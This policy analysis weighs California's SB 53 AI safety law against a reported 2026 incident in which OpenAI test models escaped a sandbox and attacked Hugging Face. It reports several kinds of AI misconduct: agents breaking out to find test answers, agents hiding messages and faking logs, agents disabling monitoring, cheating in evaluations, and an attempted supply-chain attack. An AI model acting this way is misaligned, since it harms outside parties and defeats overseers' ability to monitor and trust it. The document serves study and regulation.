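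California was still hiring staff to oversee AI when SB 53 took effect. Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) reports that the Attorney General planned to recruit an AI expert and "investigative technologists". In February 2026, according to Mediafax's *California înființează un departament de supraveghere a inteligenței artificiale*, his office was strengthening its expertise through an AI oversight programme.

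The summaries of risk from internal use have the fewest readers. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review developers' incident reports, but not these summaries. The office must restrict access to staff with a specific need to know, and the public can't obtain the summaries through a records request. The clause that lets officials forward incident reports to other agencies doesn't mention the summaries. Yet an extra reader would have been most useful for these summaries in 2026, because the models that attacked Hugging Face escaped from one of OpenAI's own tests.

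Verification is harder still. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). No court has ruled on the allegations. OpenAI told the AP that its effort to understand the problem had been "extensive and transparent" and had included detailed technical and independent reports (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

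SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to publish either number. But if the allegation is right, investigators who could ask questions learned of about three times as many incidents as the public did. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes a formal investigation that began in September and a subpoena served within weeks. Even then, the Attorney General's office complained that OpenAI had left detailed questions unanswered, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). A disclosure duty is therefore more useful to an agency that can also demand answers, and including that power in the same law requires no extra staff until the agency uses it.

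Developers' own knowledge is also limited. According to the AP, OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If monitoring misses an incident, even an honest company can't disclose it. Guha and colleagues' worry about information that nobody can collect applies here, and it weakens the first premise, because a developer that knows more than the regulator may still not know enough.

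### Weak plans

A company can comply with SB 53 by following a weak plan. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, the bill sets no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that the law requires little more than that a company choose its own voluntary plan and be honest about it. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* objects that companies write the standards for their own work and also grade it.

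The penalty for breaking a framework can even encourage developers to write vague ones. Suppose Tarn, the imaginary developer, promises to repeat its network test after every major change to a model, while a competitor promises to repeat tests "where appropriate". If both skip a test, Tarn has broken the law and its competitor probably hasn't, so Tarn's lawyers will suggest the looser wording at the next annual review. OpenAI's defence of GPT-5.3-Codex relied on wording that the company called ambiguous. Vague wording is a route to proxy compliance, where a company meets the visible requirement while doing less to reduce harm than society would want.

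SB 53 does require a framework to address ten listed topics, so a company can't leave out internal use or cybersecurity altogether, and readers can compare one company's answers with another's. The law excuses false statements made reasonably and in good faith, but that exception doesn't cover breaking the framework. The legislature noted that the major developers had already adopted frameworks voluntarily, so SB 53 probably does more to stop them from quietly dropping their commitments than to improve poor ones. Requiring specific promises, such as repeating a dangerous-capability test after each major change, would address the case of Tarn's competitor, but someone in government would first have to decide which changes count as major.

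### Employees as a check

An employee may know that a published statement is false when no outsider could. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report concerns to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager with the power to investigate. To be protected, they need reasonable cause to believe either that the company has violated the law's disclosure rules or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from catastrophic risk. The second ground partly makes up for weak plans, because it protects employees who report dangers that the company never promised to prevent.

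Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must give anyone who files a report a monthly update on the investigation, and share the reports every quarter with officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses.

Whistleblower protection requires little state capacity because employees can use a hotline that the Attorney General already runs and can enforce their protection themselves in court. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) notes that SB 53 lets whistleblowers sue but does not let private parties sue over a company's other breaches. An employee who wins can recover legal fees. Once the employee shows that reporting contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without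 the report. The state's main task is following up on reports, and a specific tip from an insider should take less time to check than a hundred-page document with no indication of where to look.

However, the protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and a late amendment removed contractors. An engineer on another team who discovers that a reported test never took place could still rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of legal violations. But the engineer would probably have no protection when reporting a danger that breaks no law. Amending the definition to cover more workers would take few resources.

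### A missing register

SB 53 doesn't require developers to register. A start-up that has raised billions of dollars but earns less than $500 million could train a model above the threshold and use it internally for a year. It would not have to file anything with the state until it released the model, unless a reportable incident occurred. Requiring developers to file a short notice when they start training would close this gap and add little work for the agency.

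Guha and colleagues object that registration criteria may not track risk and that agencies would struggle with volume, evasion and coordination. Volume is a small problem at a threshold of 10²⁶ calculations, since few companies train models on that scale. But training is becoming more efficient, and dangerous models may come to need less computation, according to the Assembly committee's analysis. If the state lowers the threshold to catch them, the number of entries will grow. Evasion remains possible at any threshold. A register limited to the largest models is still a sensible addition for a state that has just enacted a disclosure law.

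### Whether the rules improve

There has been little time to test the third premise. From January 2027, according to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026), the Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymised annual summaries of incidents, and the Attorney General will do the same for whistleblower reports. By the same date, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, taking into account whether outsiders could verify who is covered. Only the legislature can make those changes, by passing an amendment each time. An earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covered, much as Winter and Bullock advise.

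*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, has proposed amending it. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI wants developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could defeat another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. It also wants stronger protection against models that get around a developer's internal security. Both requests address what went wrong in July. But the lesson came from an attack that OpenAI had announced publicly, and there is no public sign that a filing under SB 53 contributed to that lesson.

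## Incident reporting

The public learned of the attack on Hugging Face from two company blog posts. SB 53 creates a duty to report dangerous events to the state, and there is a good argument for adopting such a duty before most other requirements. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) made that argument to the governor in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, three months before SB 53 became law. They call incident reporting a "critical first step" towards using data to judge what regulation costs and achieves.

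A regulator can define an incident by its outcome, such as an injury or a financial loss, without having to predict which part of which system will fail. One company's report can reveal a weakness that other companies share, and an agency that already oversees hospitals or banks can often use its existing powers to address it. Bommasani and colleagues also expect reporting to require fewer resources than other rules. A company has to report only when something goes wrong, and the agency waits for reports instead of monitoring anyone.

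The cost stays low only while reports are few, because someone has to read and investigate them. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that handling mandatory reports of cyber incidents would cost CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, billions of dollars over ten years. They still expect the benefits to be far larger. They also warn that many people don't report even when the law requires it, as with adverse reactions to vaccines. They advise starting with a narrow, tightly defined set of harms and widening it as the agency learns, because broad criteria elsewhere have made useful reports hard to find among the rest. SB 53 started with a narrow set of harms.

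### Noticing the event

A report starts with the developer's own monitoring. This takes no government staff, but the government has little influence over how well it works. Developers run automated filters on their models' inputs and outputs, and slower checks on stored logs. People then have to decide which alerts are real. In a July 2026 review, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues point out that more sensitive filters produce more alerts for people to check. Filters also miss a lot. In one study of cloud AI services cited in the review, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents.

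Under SB 53, the reporting deadline runs from the day the developer discovers the incident. A developer with poor monitoring may therefore never face one, and stronger monitoring brings more legal duties.

In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (May 2026), Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz tried to measure whether duties that apply after an AI system's release leave any evidence when the system fails. They started with the 1,365 records in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures drawn largely from news reports, and kept the 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026 that did not involve misuse, misinformation, scams or copyright disputes. They then used software to search each record's text and data for signs of compliance with nine provisions from the AI Act, the EU's data protection law and a voluntary American framework for managing AI risk.

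Mumtaz and colleagues examined 480 incidents and found no evidence of a formal report in 82.9% of those to which the AI Act's reporting duty seemed relevant. In 77.1% of all 480, they found no evidence of the monitoring that the Act requires after a product goes on sale. Companies had withdrawn or suspended the system in 57.5% of cases, usually after outside pressure.

These figures are weak evidence of how often companies broke the law. Many of the incidents happened before the AI Act became law in 2024, and a keyword search of newspaper articles would probably miss a confidential report to an authority. The study is better evidence that the public can find out little about whether a company reported anything.

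Mumtaz and colleagues put most weight on a comparison between incidents detected by the organisation's own monitoring and the rest. That monitoring detected only 24 of the 480 incidents, and 87.5% of those showed at least partial compliance with the monitoring duty, against 5.3% of the others. They caution that the group is small and that organisations with good monitoring may be better run in general. They also used how an incident came to light as part of their evidence of monitoring, so some of the gap follows from the method. The 5% share detected internally is probably an underestimate, because a failure that a company finds and fixes quietly seldom enters a public database.

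### The Hugging Face attack and the legal threshold

After a developer notices an event, its lawyers decide whether the law requires a report. The agency needs only a few people for this step, to write guidance and answer questions. But if the reporting threshold is too high or too low, the agency's other preparations are wasted.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack, with the filters that normally block cyberattacks switched off. The models left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. It detected and stopped the intrusion itself and announced the breach on 16 July. OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing only days after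 Hugging Face shut it down, and said so publicly on 21 July.

SB 53 requires a frontier developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director in that office, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold". The statute, which AGORA reproduces, lists four kinds of incident. The first concerns a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the model.

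| Event | Limiting words in the statute | The Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|
| "Unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights" | "that results in death or bodily injury" | No reported injury, and the target was another company's servers |
| "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | Far too small |
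| "Loss of control of a frontier model" | "causing death or bodily injury" | Loss of control, but no reported injury |
| A model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring" | "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and showing "materially increased catastrophic risk" | Open to argument |

The attack on Hugging Face fell outside the reporting categories mainly because of their wording about death and injury. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments had narrowed some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". The legislature had foreseen this type of event, since the definition of catastrophic risk explicitly includes a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. The attack did not meet that definition only because its scale was too small.

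The fourth clause is the hardest to dismiss because it requires no injury. Pho reports that, according to outside investigators OpenAI had given access, the agents left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. The law's exception covers only evaluations designed to elicit the deception itself. OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking, so on a literal reading the exception probably didn't apply, although KQED reads the law as excluding this kind of evaluation. It is less clear whether the agents' conduct showed "materially increased catastrophic risk," because SB 53 doesn't define how much of an increase is material. The developer makes that judgment first, and it has a reason to decide that nothing needs reporting.

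A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services defended the narrow threshold, telling Mission Local, which published Pho's article, that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". This aim is reasonable, because the office would learn little about AI from reports of ordinary break-ins at AI companies. But a rule could exclude these break-ins and still cover a model that attacks an outside organisation without permission.

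Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that none of the frontier companies met the thresholds for an incident report when SB 53 passed, and that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with it. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, believes the earlier bill would have covered the attack. Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their own models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems, and Pho reports that SB 53 didn't cover those incidents either.

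In the imaginary case of the developer Tarn, a customer's agent broke into a hospital supplier's server. Unless someone had been hurt, none of California's four clauses would clearly have required Tarn to report it.

Sidhu and colleagues note that New York's AI safety law has adopted California's definition. An earlier version of the New York law set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. California's SB 53 also contains a second, slightly wider definition for whistleblowers, in which the clause on model weights also covers damage to property, according to the text on FindLaw. An employee can therefore be protected for reporting an incident that the company does not have to report.

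The EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. It sets no minimum sum for harm to property or the environment. The definition belongs to the Act's rules for high-risk systems and, like most of SB 53's clauses, generally excludes near misses. The Act separately requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The Code of Practice gives its signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, a category that fits the Hugging Face attack better than anything in SB 53.

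### What officials did without a report

After the hearing, California relied on powers outside SB 53's incident clause. The California Department of Justice announced a subpoena of OpenAI and asked anyone with information about similar incidents to contact the department, in effect improvising a reporting channel. Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* reports that the Federal Trade Commission was also investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, and that attorneys general from 15 states were seeking information from OpenAI about the attack.

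A filing under SB 53 would have given investigators a date and a written account to start from. Instead, at least three sets of officials had to ask the same company similar questions. The duplication took staff time, although officials could also demand far more in each inquiry than a short incident report contains.

Governor Gavin Newsom tried to change the threshold through the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which directs state agencies to recommend changes to the law. The order refers to AI agents that worked, sometimes together, to defeat their developers' security. One change would require companies to report "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026) reports that the new definition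 should include incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face. The recommendations were due on 16 November, and CalMatters suggested they could form the basis of a special legislative session.

California sued OpenAI on the same day. Attorney General Rob Bonta called the attack "the predictable result" of a culture that puts growth before safety. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. If OpenAI is right, that is also a reason to apply a reporting duty to every lab.

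### Deadlines, triage and investigation

SB 53 gives a developer 15 days after discovering an incident to report it, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The developer can send an urgent report to any appropriate authority, including the police, instead of the Office of Emergency Services. That gets help to the scene quickly, but the first official to read the report may know nothing about AI. A 24-hour deadline is also of little use unless someone is on duty at weekends to read the reports. Emergency services already have staff on duty then, which is one advantage of having them receive the reports.

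The AI Act requires companies to report a serious incident involving a high-risk system within two days if it disrupts critical infrastructure, ten days if it causes a death, and 15 days otherwise. After two days, a company seldom knows why something went wrong, so the European Commission treats reporting as a series of steps, as Sidhu and colleagues describe. The first report covers what happened and the likely cause, and the final one gives the root cause, so the regulator has at least two documents to read for each incident. In California, by contrast, a developer that learns more after its first report may send an amended one but doesn't have to.

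Triage means deciding which reports need attention now, which can wait and which belong elsewhere. One capable person could triage a few dozen reports a year if they know enough to tell a harmless malfunction from a warning. SB 53 requires the incident form to cover only four things: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. Two very different events could look alike on such a form. Sidhu and colleagues found no standard way to classify AI incidents, so each office has to invent its own.

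*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, lists triage among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. One of its co-authors has since joined the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), so the office has been recruiting people who know the subject. The office posts its information for companies about filing under SB 53 on the page of its computer security unit (Cal OES, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*). This arrangement saves the cost of a new unit and suits an event like the Hugging Face attack, but a report about help with a biological weapon would need different readers.

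Investigation takes the most expertise. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sets out what an investigator would need after an incident involving an AI agent, a system that acts on its own through tools such as a web browser. The cause might lie in how the developer trained the agent, in the circumstances, or in an error the agent made at the time. For example, an agent might send private data to a stranger both because a web page contained hidden instructions and because the developer had not filtered them out. To separate these causes, the investigator needs the agent's activity logs, documentation of the system, access to the system, and information about the tools.

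Most of this information never becomes public, so Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep it and provide it on request. Even then, the cause of an incident may remain unclear. When an update made one of OpenAI's models excessively flattering in 2025, the company could only guess which of its changes were responsible. Logs can also be unreliable, as the faked entries in the Hugging Face case showed.

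A single investigation could easily occupy two engineers for a month. SB 53's section on incidents doesn't let the Office of Emergency Services demand logs or question employees, so the office depends on the Attorney General for anything a company won't volunteer. A serious report would therefore need staff in two agencies. CalMatters (2025) quoted an expert who expected the law's effect to depend heavily on the resources these agencies receive.

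### Aviation and vehicle defects

Two American systems have faced the same problems for decades, and both receive far more reports than any AI regulator. One of them, the Aviation Safety Reporting System, began after an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in December 1974. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake and narrowly escaped, but their warning, which might have prevented the crash, had not spread beyond their own company.

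The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme in 1975, but few pilots used it because the FAA could suspend their licences. In 1976 the FAA handed the scheme to NASA, which has no power over pilots. NASA removes identifying details before it shares reports. The FAA may not use the reports to punish anyone, except in cases of accidents or crimes. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty even if the FAA learns of it in another way.

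The system now receives around 100,000 reports a year. At least two analysts read each one, many of them retired pilots or air traffic controllers. If each reading takes ten minutes, reading alone takes about 33,000 hours a year, equivalent to roughly 20 full-time jobs.

This design transfers only partly to AI. California has copied some of the separation and confidentiality, since the Office of Emergency Services doesn't enforce SB 53 and the public can't obtain incident reports through a records request. But California offers no immunity, and the office may pass a report to other state agencies. Removing the names would achieve little because there are so few frontier developers. Anyone in the industry could identify a company from a report that its unreleased model had attacked a platform that hosts AI models.

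The FAA's immunity forgives one person's honest mistake, while similar immunity for an AI company might excuse months of careless testing. A more suitable version would protect individual engineers who report, or prevent the state from using a report filed promptly as evidence while leaving it free to investigate. Bommasani and colleagues expect reporting to work best where companies and regulators share an interest in fixing a problem, or where companies get some protection in return. Companies and regulators probably share an interest in fixing a fault that lets models attack third parties, though a lawsuit could change that.

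The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration received reports of vehicle defects but could not make proper use of them. Drivers can send it complaints, and a law passed in 2000 requires manufacturers to send it data on deaths, injuries and warranty claims. In 2014 it received roughly 78,000 complaints. One employee read them first and passed on about a tenth for closer study. Over 250 working days, that is more than 300 complaints a day, or about a minute and a half for each if the employee did nothing else.

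The agency failed to spot a faulty General Motors ignition switch linked to more than 100 deaths. In 2015, the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the agency did not check whether manufacturers' data were complete, did not follow standard statistical practice and had not properly trained the staff who screened complaints. The agency had held one of the most important clues since 2007, a report in which a Wisconsin state trooper connected the switch to airbags that had failed to open.

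More staff would have helped, but the people who received the trooper's report already had the job of looking for defects. They did not understand how the car worked well enough to recognise what the report meant. An AI office could have the same difficulty even if it received only 50 reports, compared with the vehicle agency's 78,000.

### From reports to lessons

Reporting prevents further harm mainly when other developers learn of a problem and fix it. Someone has to write a warning that is specific enough to be useful without teaching attackers anything. Writing one for an urgent flaw might take an expert a few days. The Office of Emergency Services is required to summarise the incidents it reviews just once a year, which is far too slow for a weakness that other models share. The office may forward individual reports to officials, but the law doesn't provide for warning other developers.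 Bommasani and colleagues had suggested letting agencies share anonymised findings with the industry.

Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, explain that a rising incident count can mean that AI systems have become more dangerous, that more people are using them, or that journalists have become more interested in them. They could separate these explanations fairly well only for self-driving cars. California requires companies that test these cars on public roads to report collisions, and it has records of the miles driven, so researchers can calculate a collision rate. The AI Incident Database held just 75 incidents involving self-driving cars between 2014 and early 2025. Its reports lagged the events by 170 days on average.

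No frontier developer has to publish a measure of use comparable to miles driven for cars. Without one, 80 incidents in a year might be alarming or might reflect a large amount of testing. An office could ask each developer how many hours its agents had run, which would cost little because developers already measure the computing time they pay for.

Sidhu and colleagues also ask when one incident ends and another begins, and whether a recurring failure counts once or many times. According to Pho, 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. A regulator could record that as one incident or 700, and companies that counted differently would look very different in the annual figures. The review leaves open what reports are for. A short form is enough if reports should only flag events that deserve a closer look. If researchers are to work out causes from them, companies must include technical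 details that few can supply within days. A small office should probably choose the short form and follow up a few cases itself.

### Where to set the threshold

Suppose an office has two analysts who each work 220 days a year. Reading and classifying a report takes a quarter of a day, and a proper investigation takes 20 days. These figures are invented, but they give an idea of the scale.

With a threshold as high as California's, the office may receive no reports. All 440 of its working days would then be free, but it would learn about an event like the Hugging Face attack from the news. At the other extreme, developers might have to report every alert that a person has confirmed as real. If that produced 4,000 reports a year, reading them would take 1,000 working days, more than twice what the office has, and leave no time for investigations.

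Suppose that the duty covers any loss of control, and that five developers report 80 cases each, roughly the number of incidents that California says OpenAI acknowledged. Reading the 400 reports takes 100 days, which leaves time for 17 investigations. That is enough if the analysts can identify the reports that matter. If ten of the 400 matter and the analysts choose at random, they will investigate less than one of those ten on average.

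The office could make the choice easier by requiring different kinds of reports for different events. A developer could send a notice within days when a model gains access to an outsider's systems or disables its own monitoring, whether or not anyone is hurt. It could report other losses of control as a count, with a line on each, in the quarterly summary of internal risks that large developers already send the state. The office would then have received a notice of the Hugging Face attack within days, and would have had a few dozen such notices to read instead of hundreds.

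Any first reporting threshold will be partly wrong, so it matters who can change it. Under SB 53, only the legislature can change the definition of "critical safety incident". A spokesperson for Newsom told Mission Local that the law "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs", but the Department of Technology's annual review of the law's definitions doesn't have to cover this one. Bommasani and colleagues had suggested letting the agency widen the criteria itself. An office too small to start with a broad reporting duty would benefit more from that power than from a few extra staff.

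## Evaluations of models

In April 2026, three months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that a model had carried out a network attack from start to finish. The model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, attacked a simulation of a small, weakly defended company, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). One argument for adopting evaluations before other requirements is that a regulator that waits for incident reports learns of such an ability only after a model has used it on someone. Another is that people who test models learn how models fail, and a regulator needs such people to read a safety plan, investigate an incident or judge an auditor's work.

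### From access to a decision

Evaluating a model requires access to it. AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary, and it has partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The terms of access affect what a test can measure. For its hardest test so far, a simulated network called Zero Energy, AISI used two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, with their cyber safeguards switched off. The same test run through an ordinary customer account would partly have measured how often the models refuse to hack.

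The evaluator then chooses which risks to test. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI studied more than 30 frontier systems in about two years, and its research covers fields including hacking, chemistry and biology. Hacking is probably the easiest of these to score because the evaluator can check whether a model obtained a password, while a plan for growing a pathogen needs specialists to grade it.

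Building the tests can take months. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI has 95 narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty, covering skills such as cryptography and finding flaws in software. AISI also builds "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which a model must complete many steps in sequence. The Last Ones, the range that Mythos Preview completed in April, has 32 steps.

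Zero Energy took five months to build, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the security company SpecterOps helped build it and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the defences. The fictional company has separate corporate, management and research systems, and the designers did not deliberately leave a way in. The model starts on a machine with access to the network but no login details. To succeed, it must recover a scrambled copy of the password that controls the research systems.

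GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its attempts at the cybersecurity simulation. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in eleven of twelve, and Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that an unrelated technical fault cut short the other attempt. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

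Someone then has to check how the model got its result. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. The test can also be faulty. A mistake in Zero Energy's router let both models pose as machines inside the network and reach protected services without first breaking in from outside, so the result applies to an attacker who already has a foothold. The network also had no security team watching it, lacked the latest patches and had one Windows protection switched off, but the models might have done better with more computing power or a human helper. AISI published these limitations with the results and plans to test starting positions both inside and outside the network next time.

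An evaluator's findings can depend on how much computing the model is allowed to use. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that AISI had limited models to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, on its narrow tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens. With a limit of 2.5 million, the model would have had about 3% of that, and AISI might have concluded that it couldn't break in.

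It takes many more attempts to show that a model is safe than to show that it is dangerous. A model that succeeds 78% of the time would manage twelve successes in a row only about 5% of the time, so GPT-6.2 Astra's true rate is probably higher than that. But a model that succeeds on a quarter of its attempts would still fail ten times in a row about 6% of the time. To show with similar confidence that the rate is below 1%, an evaluator would need about 300 attempts without a success. When AISI ran OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones, the model succeeded in two of ten attempts. If AISI had stopped after five, there would have been a 22% chance that it saw no success.

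The last step is a decision that the result can change. After Zero Energy, that step was mostly advice to potential victims. The NCSC urged organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours and to take offline any old system they can't scan, patch or monitor properly, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Peter Haigh, the centre's deputy chief technology officer, cautioned that the result did not prove AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

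The advice was timely because the safeguards on OpenAI's public models won't protect anyone for long if other developers release equally capable models without them. In 2026 AISI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, defenders have until the spring or summer of 2027 before open-weight models catch up, which is more time than they would have had if the first evidence had been an attack.

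### What testing costs

At the median price, the computing for twelve runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy cost about $2,000. Staff cost more, and much of that expense comes before the first run. Suppose, to use invented figures, that five people spend five months building a range, and two people then need three weeks to run each new model on it and check the results. Building the range takes 25 person-months and testing each model takes about one and a half, so the institute could test about sixteen models with the effort that went into one range. An agency that can borrow a range avoids most of the expense.

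AISI's technical team grew from more than 30 researchers in May 2024 to about 90 people by August 2025. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes standards and has no power to regulate AI developers. The two institutes tested OpenAI's o1 together in 2024, when CAISI was still the US AI Safety Institute. In 2026 they tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 and found it less capable at hacking than the leading American closed models.

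AISI also offers free software that a smaller agency could use. Its testing framework, Inspect, has been public since 2024. Newer tools help evaluators follow what an AI agent did and stop a test once the estimate is precise enough.

Testing is also dangerous, which adds to its cost. In the summer of 2026, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during an AISI exercise. AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, using seven models and 122 runs, according to its account of the incident. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face had also begun as a test. A government that wants to measure hacking ability must therefore be able to contain the models it tests. AISI has since tightened its security, and it ran Zero Energy with the internet off.

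The incident is some evidence that testing builds expertise for other duties. AISI's staff wrote the incident report, then published an analysis of why one of the models, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people install). California's Office of Emergency Services would need this kind of investigation after a serious report. In October AISI also set out the technical practices it considers most urgent for frontier developers, which a regulator could use as a starting point for a standard. But by then AISI had spent three years and a lot of money on its team. An agency that starts with three evaluators shouldn't expect the same benefit in its first year.

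### Who tests, and who can refuse

Governments can leave testing to developers, test models with the developers' agreement, or test them under a legal right to do so. Each arrangement needs different staff and gives the government a different amount of control.

| | Developer tests and reports | Government tests by agreement | Regulator tests by right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports on new models | AISI, and the US order of June 2026 | Article 92 of the EU AI Act |
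| Who chooses the tests | The developer | The government, within the terms of access | The regulator |
| If the developer refuses | No result, unless a law requires one | No result | A possible fine |
| After a bad result | The developer may delay or restrict the model | The government can warn people | The regulator can order changes |
| Public staff | A few readers | Evaluators | Evaluators and lawyers |

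Developers can test a model earlier than anyone else, but they also set the pass mark, which is a problem. OpenAI describes an evaluation for GPT-6 Astra that could block even internal use of the model if it failed to behave as intended. Outside testers are unlikely to see a model that early without an agreement or a legal right of access.

Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2 describes a biology exercise in which teams of experts used the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without it would take 15 working days. The figure for Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model, was 8.4 days. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached its next biology threshold. The blogger thezvi agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* but asked what number would have led to the opposite decision.

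The same review disputed Anthropic's decision on a separate threshold, for AI that speeds up AI research. The research group METR had just estimated that AI was making AI research at Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, although the estimate concerned a different internal model. A regulator could address part of this problem with few resources by requiring developers to publish the pass mark before testing.

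The United States chose testing by agreement. President Trump put off signing a draft executive order on frontier AI in late May 2026, then signed a version of it on 2 June. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) calls the signed version nearly identical to the draft he had put off, while *Regulating AI Development* (Koonin, 2026) describes it as a scaled-back version of a more ambitious draft.

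The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The NSA's director would use this process to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Within the same 60 days, the agencies also had to design a voluntary arrangement under which a developer can let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", which the government helps to choose. The order explicitly rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence.

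Thirty days is ample time to run a finished test, since even GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took less than two days, but it is much too short to build one. The arrangement therefore depends on tests that officials have prepared in advance, and the order provides no new money for them. The order also gives the work to security agencies, with only a consulting role for NIST. It does not mention CAISI, which has experience testing frontier models. The NSA knows a great deal about hacking, but that is the only risk the order covers, and outsiders can't use a classified result to check what a developer has published.

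The UK also relies on agreement. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, point out that the government elected in 2024 had promised to regulate the development of the most advanced AI but had not yet done so. They recommend a flexible, principles-based regulator. Without one, AISI can tell OpenAI what it found in Zero Energy but can't require the company to act on it.

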